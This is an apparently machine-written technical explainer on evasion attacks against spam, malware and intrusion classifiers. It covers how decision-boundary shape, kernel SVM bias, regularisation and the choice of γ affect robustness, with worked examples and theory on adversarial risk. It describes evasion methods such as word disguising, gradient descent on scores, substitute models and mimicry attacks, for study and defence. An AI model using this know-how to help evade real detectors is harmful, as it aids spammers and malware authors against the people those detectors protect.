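# How decision boundary shape affects evasion attacks on classifiers

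## Classifiers, decision boundaries and evasion attacks

Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors often contain a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to label inputs as legitimate or malicious. In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it legitimate. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" instead of "cheap" to get past a filter. Tampering with the training examples is a different attack, called poisoning.

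The difficulty of evading a classifier depends partly on the shape of its decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs it lets through from those it flags. The classifier has to label every possible input, including kinds that never appeared in its training examples. Some of these can fall on the legitimate side, where an attacker can use them to evade detection. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed countering this by drawing the boundary tightly around the legitimate examples, so that an attacker can get past the detector only by resembling one of them.

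### From a file to a score

A classifier of this sort works on numbers, so its designer first chooses features, which are numerical descriptions of the input. For email, a common choice is one feature per word in a fixed vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not. The PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked count how often each of about a hundred structural keywords occurs in a file. For network traffic, a designer might record how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet. Each input then becomes a list of numbers, or equivalently a point x in a feature space with one axis per feature. The classifier cannot use anything the features leave out, so it treats two PDFs with the same keyword counts as the same point, even if only one of them carries an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in the software that opens the file).

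The classifier then computes a score g(x), where g is the discriminant function, and labels x malicious if the score is zero or more and legitimate if it is below zero. The decision boundary is the set of points where g(x) = 0, and the regions on either side are the decision regions.

Suppose a toy spam filter has a vocabulary of four words. "Winner" adds 2.0 to an email's score, "cheap" adds 1.2, "meeting" subtracts 1.0 and "agenda" subtracts 1.5. The filter also subtracts 1.0 from every email's score. A message containing "winner" and "cheap" scores 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, so the filter flags it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score drops to −0.3 and the message goes through. Hardly any real emails combine those four words, and the training set may well have contained none, but the filter still labels the message.

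Detectors make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that it misses. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that it catches. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. In spam filtering, false positives are worse, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) note in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, because losing a legitimate email harms the user far more than receiving a stray advertisement. Researchers comparing detectors therefore often fix the false positive rate first, for example at 0.5%, and then count how many attacks get through.

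### Families of classifier

The toy filter is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its boundary is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The region classified as legitimate therefore extends as far as the features allow, well beyond the farthest legitimate example.

A basic support vector machine (SVM) is linear too. Training picks the flat boundary between the two classes with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example, while allowing some examples on the wrong side. To make the boundary curve, the designer adds a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The score then becomes a weighted sum of the similarities between x and certain training examples. Malicious examples raise the score and legitimate ones lower it. The RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), matters most for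 enclosure because the similarity falls towards zero as x moves away from the training example z.

A neural network computes weighted sums in layers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum before passing it to the next layer, so its boundary can take very complicated shapes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single features ("more than three embedded scripts?"), so the forest's boundary is made up of steps.

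All of these are normally two-class classifiers, trained to separate legitimate from malicious examples. A one-class SVM trains on a single class, usually the legitimate one, and flags whatever lies outside the region it has learned. That suits intrusion detection, where new attacks are missing from the training data. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection* (2019) describes one-class classifiers as intrinsically more robust to attack, because their acceptance region is closed, but less accurate when nobody is attacking. Without examples of the other class, there is no good way to determine during training where the closed region should end. In network monitoring, this leads to false alarms, because plenty of unusual traffic is harmless, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a book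 chapter that extends the 2013 work.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for a changed version x that solves the following problem:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance measure and d_max is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A score just below zero would be enough to evade the classifier, but the designer can catch such samples by slightly adjusting the threshold. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as low as the budget permits.

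In the toy filter, let the distance be the number of words changed. A budget of one is too small, because disguising "winner" with a misspelling still leaves a score of 0.2. With a budget of two, the spammer disguises "winner", adds "agenda" and reaches −1.3. In the best attack on any linear filter of this type, the attacker starts with the words that have the largest absolute weights, disguising those that raise the score and adding those that lower it until the budget runs out. Against a curved boundary, the attacker can use the gradient of g, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, to lower the score in small steps. This descent can get stuck before it reaches the legitimate region. Random forests have no usable gradient, so an attack on them needs another kind of search, or a smoother stand-in model on which to develop the attack.

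The distance should reflect how much the changes weaken the attack. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues gives two examples: heavily edited spam conveys its message less well, and a bloated PDF takes longer to transmit and so infects fewer machines. Some changes are impractical however large a distance is allowed. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy because the format lets anyone append a new version to an existing document. The 2013 attacks on PDF detectors therefore follow an add-only constraint, under which keyword counts can never fall. Under the same constraint, the toy spammer could not disguise "winner" and would have to settle for −0.3.

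An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier and can compute g directly. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, to give the designer something close to a worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker usually collects similar data, labels them by querying the target if possible, trains a substitute classifier and attacks it, hoping that the same attack will work on the target.

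It is probably unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in their survey *Wild Patterns* that an attacker must at least find out whether a malware detector examines a program's code or its behaviour when run. Inserting code that never executes will not affect a detector that examines behaviour.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

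A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's detection rate, at a fixed false positive rate, against the attack budget. At a budget of zero, it shows the detection rate on unmodified inputs. The curve falls as the budget grows, and it falls more slowly for the more secure of two classifiers. Some papers plot the false negative rate instead, so the curve rises, and a slower rise indicates a more secure classifier.

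An experiment by Biggio, Fumera and Roli shows why the whole curve is worth drawing. They trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Four were linear SVMs and four used logistic regression, another method for learning a linear classifier. The filters' vocabularies ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The performance measure summarised detection over all false positive rates up to 10%. On unmodified email the eight filters did about equally well, so a designer looking only at that test could have picked any of them. Their performance differed once the simulated spammer began adding and disguising words. Every filter failed completely at some point between 30 and 50 changed words, but logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best however many words the spammer was allowed to change.

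The curve depends on the attack as much as on the classifier. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested their own PDF detector, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. They guessed that the classifier's nonlinear transformation made it robust. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation and argue that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. This matters particularly for enclosure because a closed boundary generally needs a nonlinear classifier, which a weak attack can make look safer than it is.

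### Evasion research before 2013

Formal work on evasion grew out of efforts to block spam. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues' *Adversarial Classification* dropped the usual assumption that data don't depend on the classifier, and studied an adversary who manipulates the data to produce false negatives. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering a linear classifier.

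Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to classifiers in which at least one of the two decision regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They considered an attacker who can submit inputs and see the labels, and who wants to evade the classifier while keeping a weighted sum of the feature changes small. Such an attacker can find an evading input for which this sum is close to the minimum without mapping the whole boundary, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

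This family includes classifiers with flat boundaries and anomaly detectors that put a sphere around normal data, so the theory already covered some enclosing classifiers. For these, a closed boundary does not by itself make it hard for an attacker to find the smallest change that evades detection. It might still force that change to be large, which is what a defender would want.

Intrusion detection researchers had meanwhile been attacking detectors that model only normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto (2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their target, pH, learned which short patterns of system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) occur when a program runs normally, and treated unfamiliar patterns as suspicious. They adapted an existing exploit so that its calls looked normal to pH, partly by adding calls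 with no relevant effect, and the exploit still worked. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) similarly shaped attack traffic to fit the profile of normal byte frequencies used by PAYL, a network detector.

Detectors like pH and PAYL already come close to enclosure, since they flag departures from normal behaviour. Both attacks got past them by imitating normal behaviour while still doing what they were designed to do. The attacker had a good deal of room to do this because the features were coarse. pH used call patterns without the calls' arguments, and PAYL used byte counts without the order of the bytes.

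### The enclosure claim and its premises

The 2013 paper went beyond this earlier work with an attack on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including kernel SVMs and neural networks, and tested it on PDF malware detection. The claim about enclosure appears in the paper's conclusion, inferred from a two-dimensional illustration. An attacker can escape a boundary that encloses the malicious examples simply by moving away from them, but if the boundary encloses the legitimate examples, the attacker has to end up among those. Biggio and colleagues therefore concluded that the more closely the boundary fits the legitimate examples, the more an attacker has to imitate them. They added that imitation may not always be possible, because a malicious PDF or network packet must still contain a valid exploit.

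They suggested that designers penalise blind spots during training, meaning regions with almost no data that the classifier still labels legitimate. They expected that designers would probably have to balance the gain in security against a higher false positive rate. They proposed enclosure as a defence but did not test it, since their experiments used standard classifiers without the penalty. Biggio and colleagues repeat the claim as a design guideline in their 2014 chapter, add that the attacker may be unable to alter some features, and give the same warning about false positives.

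For enclosure to work as a defence, six things have to be true:

1. Classifiers trained to separate two classes leave blind spots.
2. Attackers can reach those blind spots, within their budget and constraints, and use them.
3. Enclosing the legitimate class removes the blind spots.
4. The attacker must then imitate legitimate inputs.
5. Imitation conflicts with keeping the attack working.
6. The extra false positives are bearable.

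We can expect blind spots because, as Biggio and Roli explain, a training procedure can assign an empty region to either class with almost no increase in its error on the training data. Training therefore doesn't favour the label "malicious" there. This doesn't establish whether an attacker who can only add keywords, and only a few of them, can reach such a region.

The argument seems weakest where it relies on a conflict between imitating legitimate inputs and carrying out a working attack, because that conflict depends more on the features than on the boundary. As Biggio and Roli also stress, no learning algorithm can tell an attack from a legitimate input if their features match. In the toy filter, an enclosing boundary would stop the odd message that contains all four words, but not spam that avoids "winner" and "cheap" and reads like a meeting invitation. The boundary doesn't determine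 whether such spam can still sell anything.

Sometimes imitating legitimate data only makes an attack more expensive. Around 2006, spammers began putting their text into images. The 2014 chapter discusses what would have happened if they had also copied the visual features of legitimate pictures. Their images would have needed more colours and elements, which would have made the files larger and more expensive to send. That expense can deter a bulk spammer without deterring a determined intruder.

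The premises are so different that no single kind of evidence covers them all. Theory addresses why blind spots arise and how many false positives a tight boundary produces. Simulated attacks, which usually alter the feature vector directly, can show whether attackers reach the blind spots and whether enclosure drives them towards the legitimate data. But an altered vector of keyword counts is not a working attack, so testing whether imitating legitimate data interferes with an attack's function requires attacks that produce working malware or valid traffic. Experiments on deep image networks test whether enclosure removes the blind spots at all, since these classifiers draw their boundaries in a learned feature space where a small change to the pixels can move an input a long way. False positives are a particular concern for language-model guardrails, which screen the prompts users send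 to a chatbot, because acceptable prompts are so varied that a boundary drawn tightly around a sample of them may exclude many others.

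## Why separating classifiers leave gaps and how kernels can close them

Blind spots arise because training barely penalises a classifier for failing to label an empty region malicious. The goal of training is to minimise the expected error, which is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input drawn at random. Where p(x), the density of inputs of either class, is close to zero, a wrong label adds almost nothing to this error.

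Suppose half of all inputs are malicious, and a region A contains one in every 10,000 legitimate inputs and no malicious ones. Labelling A malicious raises the expected error by just 0.005 percentage points, and avoiding that increase is the only reason to label A legitimate.

An attack changes which inputs occur where. Let a(x) be the altered version of a malicious input x, and assume that legitimate inputs stay as they were. The expected error of a classifier f then rises by

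E[ℓ(y, f(a(x))) − ℓ(y, f(x))]

Here y is the true label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E averages over inputs as they were before the attack. Legitimate inputs cancel out, so the whole increase comes from malicious inputs that now get through. If attackers move 5% of malicious inputs into A and the classifier labels A legitimate, the error rises by 2.5 percentage points. That is 500 times the error that labeling A malicious would have added. Flagging A therefore makes sense even though no attack has ever appeared there, provided attackers have a reasonable chance of finding it.

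This calculation covers one region, but an enclosing classifier flags all of them. It therefore wrongly flags the legitimate inputs that don't resemble anything in the training set, and these can be a large share of all legitimate inputs even if each region contains few. The designer can't determine this share from the training data. If none of 10,000 randomly drawn examples falls in a region, the region may still hold up to about 0.03% of all inputs (at 95% confidence), and there may be many such regions.

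### How much of the space is empty

The empty part of a feature space grows very quickly with the number of features. The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions (a circle in a square), 52% in three, about 0.25% in ten, and about 0.0000025% in twenty. If the legitimate data occupied such a ball, nearly all of a ten-dimensional feature space would lie outside it.

The same is true of word features. A vocabulary of 200 words has 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, so no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A spammer who can change only a few words can't reach most of these combinations, but can still produce about 2.6 billion versions of a single email with up to five changes, many of which won't be in the training set.

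In the doctoral thesis *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) attributes blind spots to the learning algorithm and successful imitation to the features. Enclosure can improve the algorithm but not the features.

### Linear classifiers

The data constrain the labels of empty regions so little that these labels depend mostly on the type of function the designer chose. A linear classifier computes g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of feature weights, with Euclidean length ‖w‖₂, and b is a constant. If an attacker moves a malicious input in the direction opposite to w, its score falls by ‖w‖₂ per unit of distance, so it reaches the boundary after a distance of g(x)/‖w‖₂. Moving it further in the same direction never brings it back across the boundary, because the legitimate region is a half-space with no far edge, whatever the weights are.

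Limits on the features, such as a cap on a count, can make this region finite, but it still contains all the unfamiliar combinations on the legitimate side of the boundary.

The designer of a linear classifier can make the boundary harder to reach, usually through regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) argue that the best penalty depends on how the attacker changes inputs. A sparse attack changes a few features, possibly by a lot, and its size is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, ‖x − x′‖₁. Spammers who want to alter as few words as possible make sparse attacks. A dense attack, such as slightly blurring an image, changes many features a little, and its size is measured by the Euclidean distance, ‖x − x′‖₂.

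Let Δg = g(x) − g(x′) be the drop in score when an attacker changes x into x′. For a linear classifier, this drop has the following limits:

- Sparse attack: Δg ≤ ‖w‖∞ × ‖x − x′‖₁, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight.
- Dense attack: Δg ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖x − x′‖₂.

An attacker can reach the sparse limit by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, if that feature can move far enough. The attacker can reach the dense limit by moving the sample directly against w. The designer should therefore penalise the largest weight to defend against sparse attacks, which gives an infinity-norm SVM. For dense attacks, the designer should penalise the length of w, as a standard SVM already does.

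Penalising the largest weight tends to even the weights out. In the toy spam filter, whose four weights have absolute values of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.5, changing two words can lower the score by up to 3.5. If the same total weight were spread evenly, at 1.425 per word, changing two words could lower it by at most 2.85.

Demontis and colleagues also support their choice of penalty with a theorem from *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008). Xu and colleagues consider an adversary who can shift the training examples by a total of at most c. They prove that training an SVM without regularisation against the worst such shifts gives the same classifier as training it on the original examples with a penalty of c‖w‖. The norm in the penalty has to match the one that measures the shifts, so it is the infinity norm for sparse shifts and the 2-norm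 for dense ones. The theorem requires that no flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly. There is then always an example on the wrong side, and the adversary can do the most damage by using all of c to shift it, which raises the training loss by exactly c‖w‖.

This adversary is quite different from an evader because it spreads one budget across the whole training set and may also shift legitimate examples. An evader has a separate budget for each malicious input and leaves legitimate inputs alone. The limits on Δg describe evasion directly, so they are a better basis for choosing the penalty.

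The experiments by Demontis and colleagues agree with the theory. They trained SVMs with five different penalties on spam and PDF malware, and under sparse attacks the infinity-norm SVM lost performance most slowly. They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 to make classifiers label it an 8. A sparse attack fooled the standard SVM but not the infinity-norm SVM, and a dense attack did the reverse.

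Spreading weight evenly across features means the classifier has to store and compute nearly all of them, which is a burden on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore propose an "octagonal" penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The ‖w‖₁ part pushes many weights to exactly zero. On the PDF data, 69% of the weights were zero, and the classifier was still more secure than a standard SVM. However, all of these penalties leave the boundary flat and the legitimate region open.

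### What an RBF classifier does far from its data

An SVM with an RBF kernel computes

g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The weight αᵢ is positive for malicious examples, negative for legitimate ones, and zero for examples that the SVM doesn't use.

Far from all the training examples, every similarity k(x, xᵢ) is close to zero, so the score is close to b. If D is the distance from x to the nearest training example and S is the sum of the absolute weights, the score differs from b by at most S·exp(−γD²). When S is larger than |b|, the score therefore has the same sign as b once D exceeds √(ln(S/|b|)/γ).

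The sign of b therefore determines which class the boundary encloses. If b is positive, the legitimate region is bounded and everything far away is classified as malicious. If b is negative, the malicious region is bounded and the attacker can evade detection by moving far enough in any direction. If b is zero, the outcome depends on the arrangement of the training examples.

Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove this for recognition systems that must reject objects of unknown classes. They assign positive scores to the class they want to bound, so their condition is a negative b. They point out that the result holds for any kernel that approaches zero as distance grows, and that at least one of the two classes is always unbounded.

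They also trained RBF SVMs on 22 data sets to check which sign occurs in practice. The single class was bounded in 98.5% of cases when the classifier separated it from all the others combined, and in 50.3% when the classifier separated it from one other class. They explain this informally by saying that the combined class is larger and tends to surround the single one.

An SVM trained to detect malware could enclose either the legitimate files or the malware. Varied malicious examples that surround the legitimate ones would help it enclose the legitimate files, as the defender wants. But if a few families of malware sit among a large and varied collection of legitimate files, the SVM is likely to enclose the malware.

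A limiting case shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose γ is so large that the training examples have almost no similarity to each other, and that the SVM fits them all, with a score of +1 for each malicious example and −1 for each legitimate one. A malicious example then needs a weight of 1 − b, and a legitimate one needs a weight of −(1 + b). SVM training requires all the weights to add up to zero, so with m malicious and n legitimate examples,

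b = (m − n)/(m + n)

With 1,000 malicious and 3,000 legitimate examples, b is −0.5, and the classifier encloses the malicious class. Collecting more legitimate data, which usually improves a detector, pushes b in the wrong direction here.

A nonlinear boundary, including a random forest's, is thus not necessarily closed. If a tree's highest threshold for the number of embedded scripts is three, it treats a file with four scripts the same as one with a thousand. Forests also have no b to adjust, and Russu instead combines a forest with one-class SVMs.

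### A worked example

Take a single feature, with one malicious training example at +1 and one legitimate example at −1. Let γ = 1 and let the weights be +1 and −1, so that

g(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²) + b

An SVM trained on these two points would set b to zero, by symmetry. A designer can change b afterwards by moving the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more inputs, as raising b would.

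The table compares three values of b for an attacker who starts at +1. The false positive rate is calculated assuming that legitimate inputs are normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1.

| b | Inputs labelled malicious | Increase in x needed to evade | Decrease in x needed to evade | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.07 to 2.52 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 and above | impossible | 1.00 | 16% |
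| +0.1 | below −2.52 and above −0.07 | impossible | 1.07 | 24% |

Suppose the attacker can only increase x, like someone who can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. With b = −0.1, the attacker can evade the classifier by raising x above 2.52, where legitimate inputs are extremely rare, but with b = +0.1, no increase in x is enough. An attacker who can decrease x can evade the classifier in every case by moving towards the legitimate example, and enclosure only slightly increases the distance required.

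Closing the boundary raises the false positive rate from 14% to 24%. About two thirds of this increase comes from legitimate inputs below −2.52, on the far side from the malicious example. Flagging inputs there does not stop an attacker who starts at +1 and can only increase x. It would help only against malicious inputs that reach the far side another way, such as a new kind of malware.

Against the attacker who can only add, b = 0 works just as well, with a false positive rate of only 16%. But the score at x = 6 is about 10⁻¹¹, so with almost any increase in the threshold, the classifier would label that point legitimate. A designer who raised the threshold by 0.1 to cut false positives from 16% to 14% would reopen the gap.

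This can easily happen because designers often choose the threshold to meet a target for false positives. With a 1% target, the classifier in this example would label only inputs between about 0.93 and 1.13 as malicious. The classes overlap much more here than in a good detector, but a stricter target lowers b regardless of how much they overlap. Designers should therefore check the sign of b after setting the threshold.

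The example also shows how an attack can miss a gap. With b = −0.1, the score rises very slightly as x increases from +1, then falls. An attacker who can only increase x and follows the gradient in very small steps would stop at the starting point and conclude that evasion was impossible. A slightly larger first step would get past the rise.

### How fast the score can fall

The limit b describes the classifier only at a great distance. Attackers have budgets, so it also matters how quickly the score can fall nearby. Russu's thesis derives an upper bound on Δg for kernel classifiers and bases its design advice on it. The bound covers the RBF kernel and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖₁), which uses the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance. For the RBF kernel, it is

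Δg ≤ Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (1 − exp(−γ‖x′ − x‖²))

The worked example shows that this bound is wrong. If the attacker moves from +1 to −1, the formula gives a maximum drop of 0.96, but the score falls by 1.96.

The derivation has two errors. One is the assumption that the squared distance from x′ to xᵢ is at most the squared distance from x′ to x plus the squared distance from x to xᵢ. Ordinary distances obey this rule, the triangle inequality, but squared distances don't. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. The Laplacian kernel avoids this problem because it doesn't square the distance.

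The derivation then multiplies an inequality by each αᵢ and adds up the results. The weights of legitimate examples are negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so this step fails for both kernels. With a Laplacian kernel in the worked example, the formula gives a maximum drop of 0.75, but the actual drop is 1.73. The bound in effect omits the drop in score that an attacker can achieve through imitation, which means moving closer to legitimate examples.

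The result about b doesn't depend on any of this, because it follows directly from the similarities fading to zero.

A correct bound is available from the kernel geometry that Xu and colleagues use. An SVM with a kernel is a linear classifier in another, implicit space. For either of these kernels, the distance between x and x′ in that space is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). The limit for dense attacks on linear classifiers applies there, so

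Δg ≤ W √(2 − 2k(x, x′)), where W² = ΣΣ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

W is the length of the weight vector in the implicit space, which standard SVM training already penalises. In the worked example, this bound is 1.96 for the RBF kernel and 1.73 for the Laplacian, which exactly match the actual drops. The bound can be loose in other cases, because an attacker may not be able to produce an input that moves in the worst direction of the implicit space.

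### Choosing the kernel, the costs and γ

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, conclude that the choice of kernel is crucial for nonlinear classifiers, and that setting unequal error costs and changing the kernel's parameters can make the boundary enclose the legitimate data better. The thesis recommends a Laplacian kernel against sparse attacks, an RBF kernel against dense ones, different costs for errors on the two classes, and a smaller γ, especially for malicious examples. Each recommendation needs checking separately because the argument for them rests partly on the faulty bound.

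By the corrected bound, a good kernel keeps the altered input similar to the original. This supports using the RBF kernel against dense attacks. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels in an image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the RBF similarity between the original and altered images is 0.92, while the Laplacian similarity is 0.0004.

The case for using the Laplacian kernel to defend against sparse attacks is weaker. If every feature is either 0 or 1, as in many spam filters, the absolute difference between two values equals its square, so the Laplacian and RBF kernels are identical at the same γ. If features range from 0 to 1, squaring shrinks fractional differences, so the RBF similarity is never below the Laplacian one at the same γ. The Laplacian kernel has an advantage when single features change by more than 1, as unscaled keyword counts can. Designers also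 tune γ separately for each kernel, so they need an experiment to determine which is better for a given detector.

In an SVM, the parameter C sets how heavily training penalises errors and limits the weight of any example. Russu suggests a lower C for malicious examples, which would reduce their weights and therefore how much an attacker can lower the score by moving away from them.

But this can work against enclosure. In the limiting case where training examples have almost no similarity to each other and the classes are equal in size, limiting the malicious weights to 0.5 forces the legitimate weights to shrink to match, and b becomes −0.5. The classifier then encloses the malicious class. Limiting the legitimate weights to 0.5 instead gives b = +0.5, which encloses the legitimate class but accepts more errors on it. Russu warns that it is hard to generalize, because the weights depend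 on the data and the designer may adjust b afterwards. Russu chose the costs by simulating attacks during training. In a test on PDF malware, unequal costs worked better than unequal values of γ.

Lowering γ makes similarity fade more slowly with distance, so for a given W the score can't change as quickly. It also loosens the boundary. In the worked example with b = +0.1 and the same weights, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 widens the legitimate region from about 2.4 to 5.4 units. The region stays closed but includes more empty space.

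Lowering γ only for malicious examples extends their influence further than that of legitimate ones. In the worked example, if γ is 0.1 for the malicious example and b is −0.1, an attacker who can only increase x has to raise it to 5.80 instead of 2.52. The gap remains, because the score still tends to b, and the false positive rate rises to about 41% unless the designer adjusts the classifier again. Using two values of γ also makes the kernel asymmetric, so standard SVM training may not converge. To avoid this, Russu treats the similarities to the training examples as new features and trains a linear SVM on them.

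*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han, 2017) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about smoothness. In experiments on handwritten digits and spam, carefully making the kernel less smooth (raising γ, for an RBF kernel) significantly increased robustness to gradient-descent attacks.

The two findings are compatible, because an attack can fail even when the classifier isn't secure. At a distance of 2 from a training example, the slope of the RBF similarity is about 0.07 when γ = 1, but about 0.00000004 when γ = 5. A gradient attack then has almost no slope to follow, even if an evading input exists a little further away. Researchers call this gradient masking. Han's result concerns the gradient method, and the same paper proposes a different attack, based on the ratio between the two classes' contributions to the score. A higher γ may therefore stop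 gradient attacks without removing the blind spots.

### Controlling b directly

Since b determines which class is enclosed, a designer can also use the training objective to control its sign. Mendes Júnior and colleagues' Specialized SVM adds a term λb to the quantity that training minimises. With the signs used here, the term would be −λb, so a larger λ pushes b upwards. They prove that for C of at least 1, some allowed value of λ gives b the required sign. During tuning, they discard any setting that gives the wrong sign. If the final classifier still has the wrong sign, the remedy is to retrain with a larger λ.

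This is similar to the penalty on blind spots that Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013, but it guarantees only that the legitimate region is finite, not that it fits the data closely, so blind spots can remain inside the boundary. Mendes Júnior and colleagues also tested their method on unfamiliar classes of objects, which don't adapt to the classifier as an attacker would.

How closely the boundary fits depends largely on γ, and the right value changes with the number of features. Two points drawn at random from a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 have an average squared distance of about 17. With γ = 1, their similarity is typically below one in a million. Almost every new input, legitimate or not, then gets a score close to b, so a classifier with a positive b flags nearly everything. To avoid this, the designer has to lower γ roughly in inverse proportion to the number of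 features, which lets new legitimate inputs through but also admits more of the empty space around them.

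## What theory says a tight boundary costs

A tight boundary runs close to legitimate inputs, so a small change can push a legitimate input across it and cause a false alarm. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) works out how a boundary's position affects a classifier's errors when an attacker can move any input, legitimate or malicious, by up to a distance r.

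### Inputs near the boundary

Let η(x) be the probability that an input with features x is malicious. The best possible classifier flags x whenever η(x) is at least ½, but it still makes mistakes where legitimate and malicious inputs share the same features. The ordinary excess risk E₀(f) of a classifier f is its error rate minus that of the best classifier. For the adversarial excess risk E_r(f), Zhang and colleagues count an input as an error if f gives the wrong label to any point within r of it, then subtract the best classifier's ordinary error rate.

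They also define the boundary susceptibility probability, B_r(f), as the probability that an input has a point within r of it that f labels differently. Its value depends only on where inputs occur and where the boundary runs. For every classifier and every distribution of inputs,

½(E₀(f) + B_r(f)) ≤ E_r(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B_r(f)

If a detector has an ordinary excess risk of 1% and 9% of inputs lie within distance r of its boundary, its adversarial excess risk is between 5% and 10%.

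The proof works through one input x at a time. If f labels everything within r of x the same way, the attacker can't affect the outcome, and x contributes only to the ordinary excess risk. If both labels occur within r of x, the attacker can cause an error whichever class x belongs to. The contribution to E_r(f) is then 1 minus the best classifier's chance of error at x, which is at least half, and at most all, of what x contributes to E₀(f) and B_r(f) together.

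### Why some of the cost is unavoidable

A designer can lower B_r(f) by simplifying the boundary, but only up to a point. Suppose legitimate inputs dominate some stretch of feature space except for a pocket of width h, where malicious inputs are slightly more common. The classifier can erase the pocket by labelling the whole stretch legitimate, which lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. If it keeps the pocket, the boundary must run through the stretch, and an attacker can change the label of inputs in a zone about r wide.

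Erasing the pocket adds more loss the further η is from ½ inside it. Zhang and colleagues let η differ from ½ by about h^β, where β measures how smoothly η varies, so erasing the pocket adds a loss of about h^β × h = h^(β+1). Every classifier therefore has a loss on the pocket of at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and r, up to a constant factor.

The worst case is a feature space with many pockets for which h^(β+1) is about r, so that erasing a pocket adds about as much error as retaining it. The number of such pockets depends on how often η is close to ½. Zhang and colleagues assume that the share of inputs for which η is within t of ½ is at most proportional to t^α. If αβ is below 1, the unavoidable added error in the worst case is proportional to r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). With β = 1 and α = ½ that is r^0.75, so halving the attacker's reach cuts the added error by about 40%. If αβ is above 1, the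 added error is proportional to r. More data doesn't reduce this unavoidable error, because it remains even for a designer who knows the distribution exactly.

Erasing pockets makes a classifier more robust but lowers its ordinary accuracy. To quantify this tradeoff, Zhang and colleagues cap the ordinary excess risk at ε and calculate the lowest adversarial excess risk that any method can guarantee. With β = 1, α = ½, r = 0.01 and plenty of data, and up to constant factors, the attack adds 0.10 to the risk when ε is 0.001 or less, 0.046 when ε is 0.01, and 0.032 when ε is 0.032. Raising ε further does not reduce the added risk.

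One classifier therefore cannot always achieve both the best ordinary accuracy and the best robustness, though the gap may be small. In one case with n training examples and r = 1/√n, requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the adversarial excess risk by about n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the amount of smoothing by testing the classifier either under attack or on unmodified inputs. Testing under attack gave a much lower B_r(f) at larger r, and ordinary errors rose only modestly.

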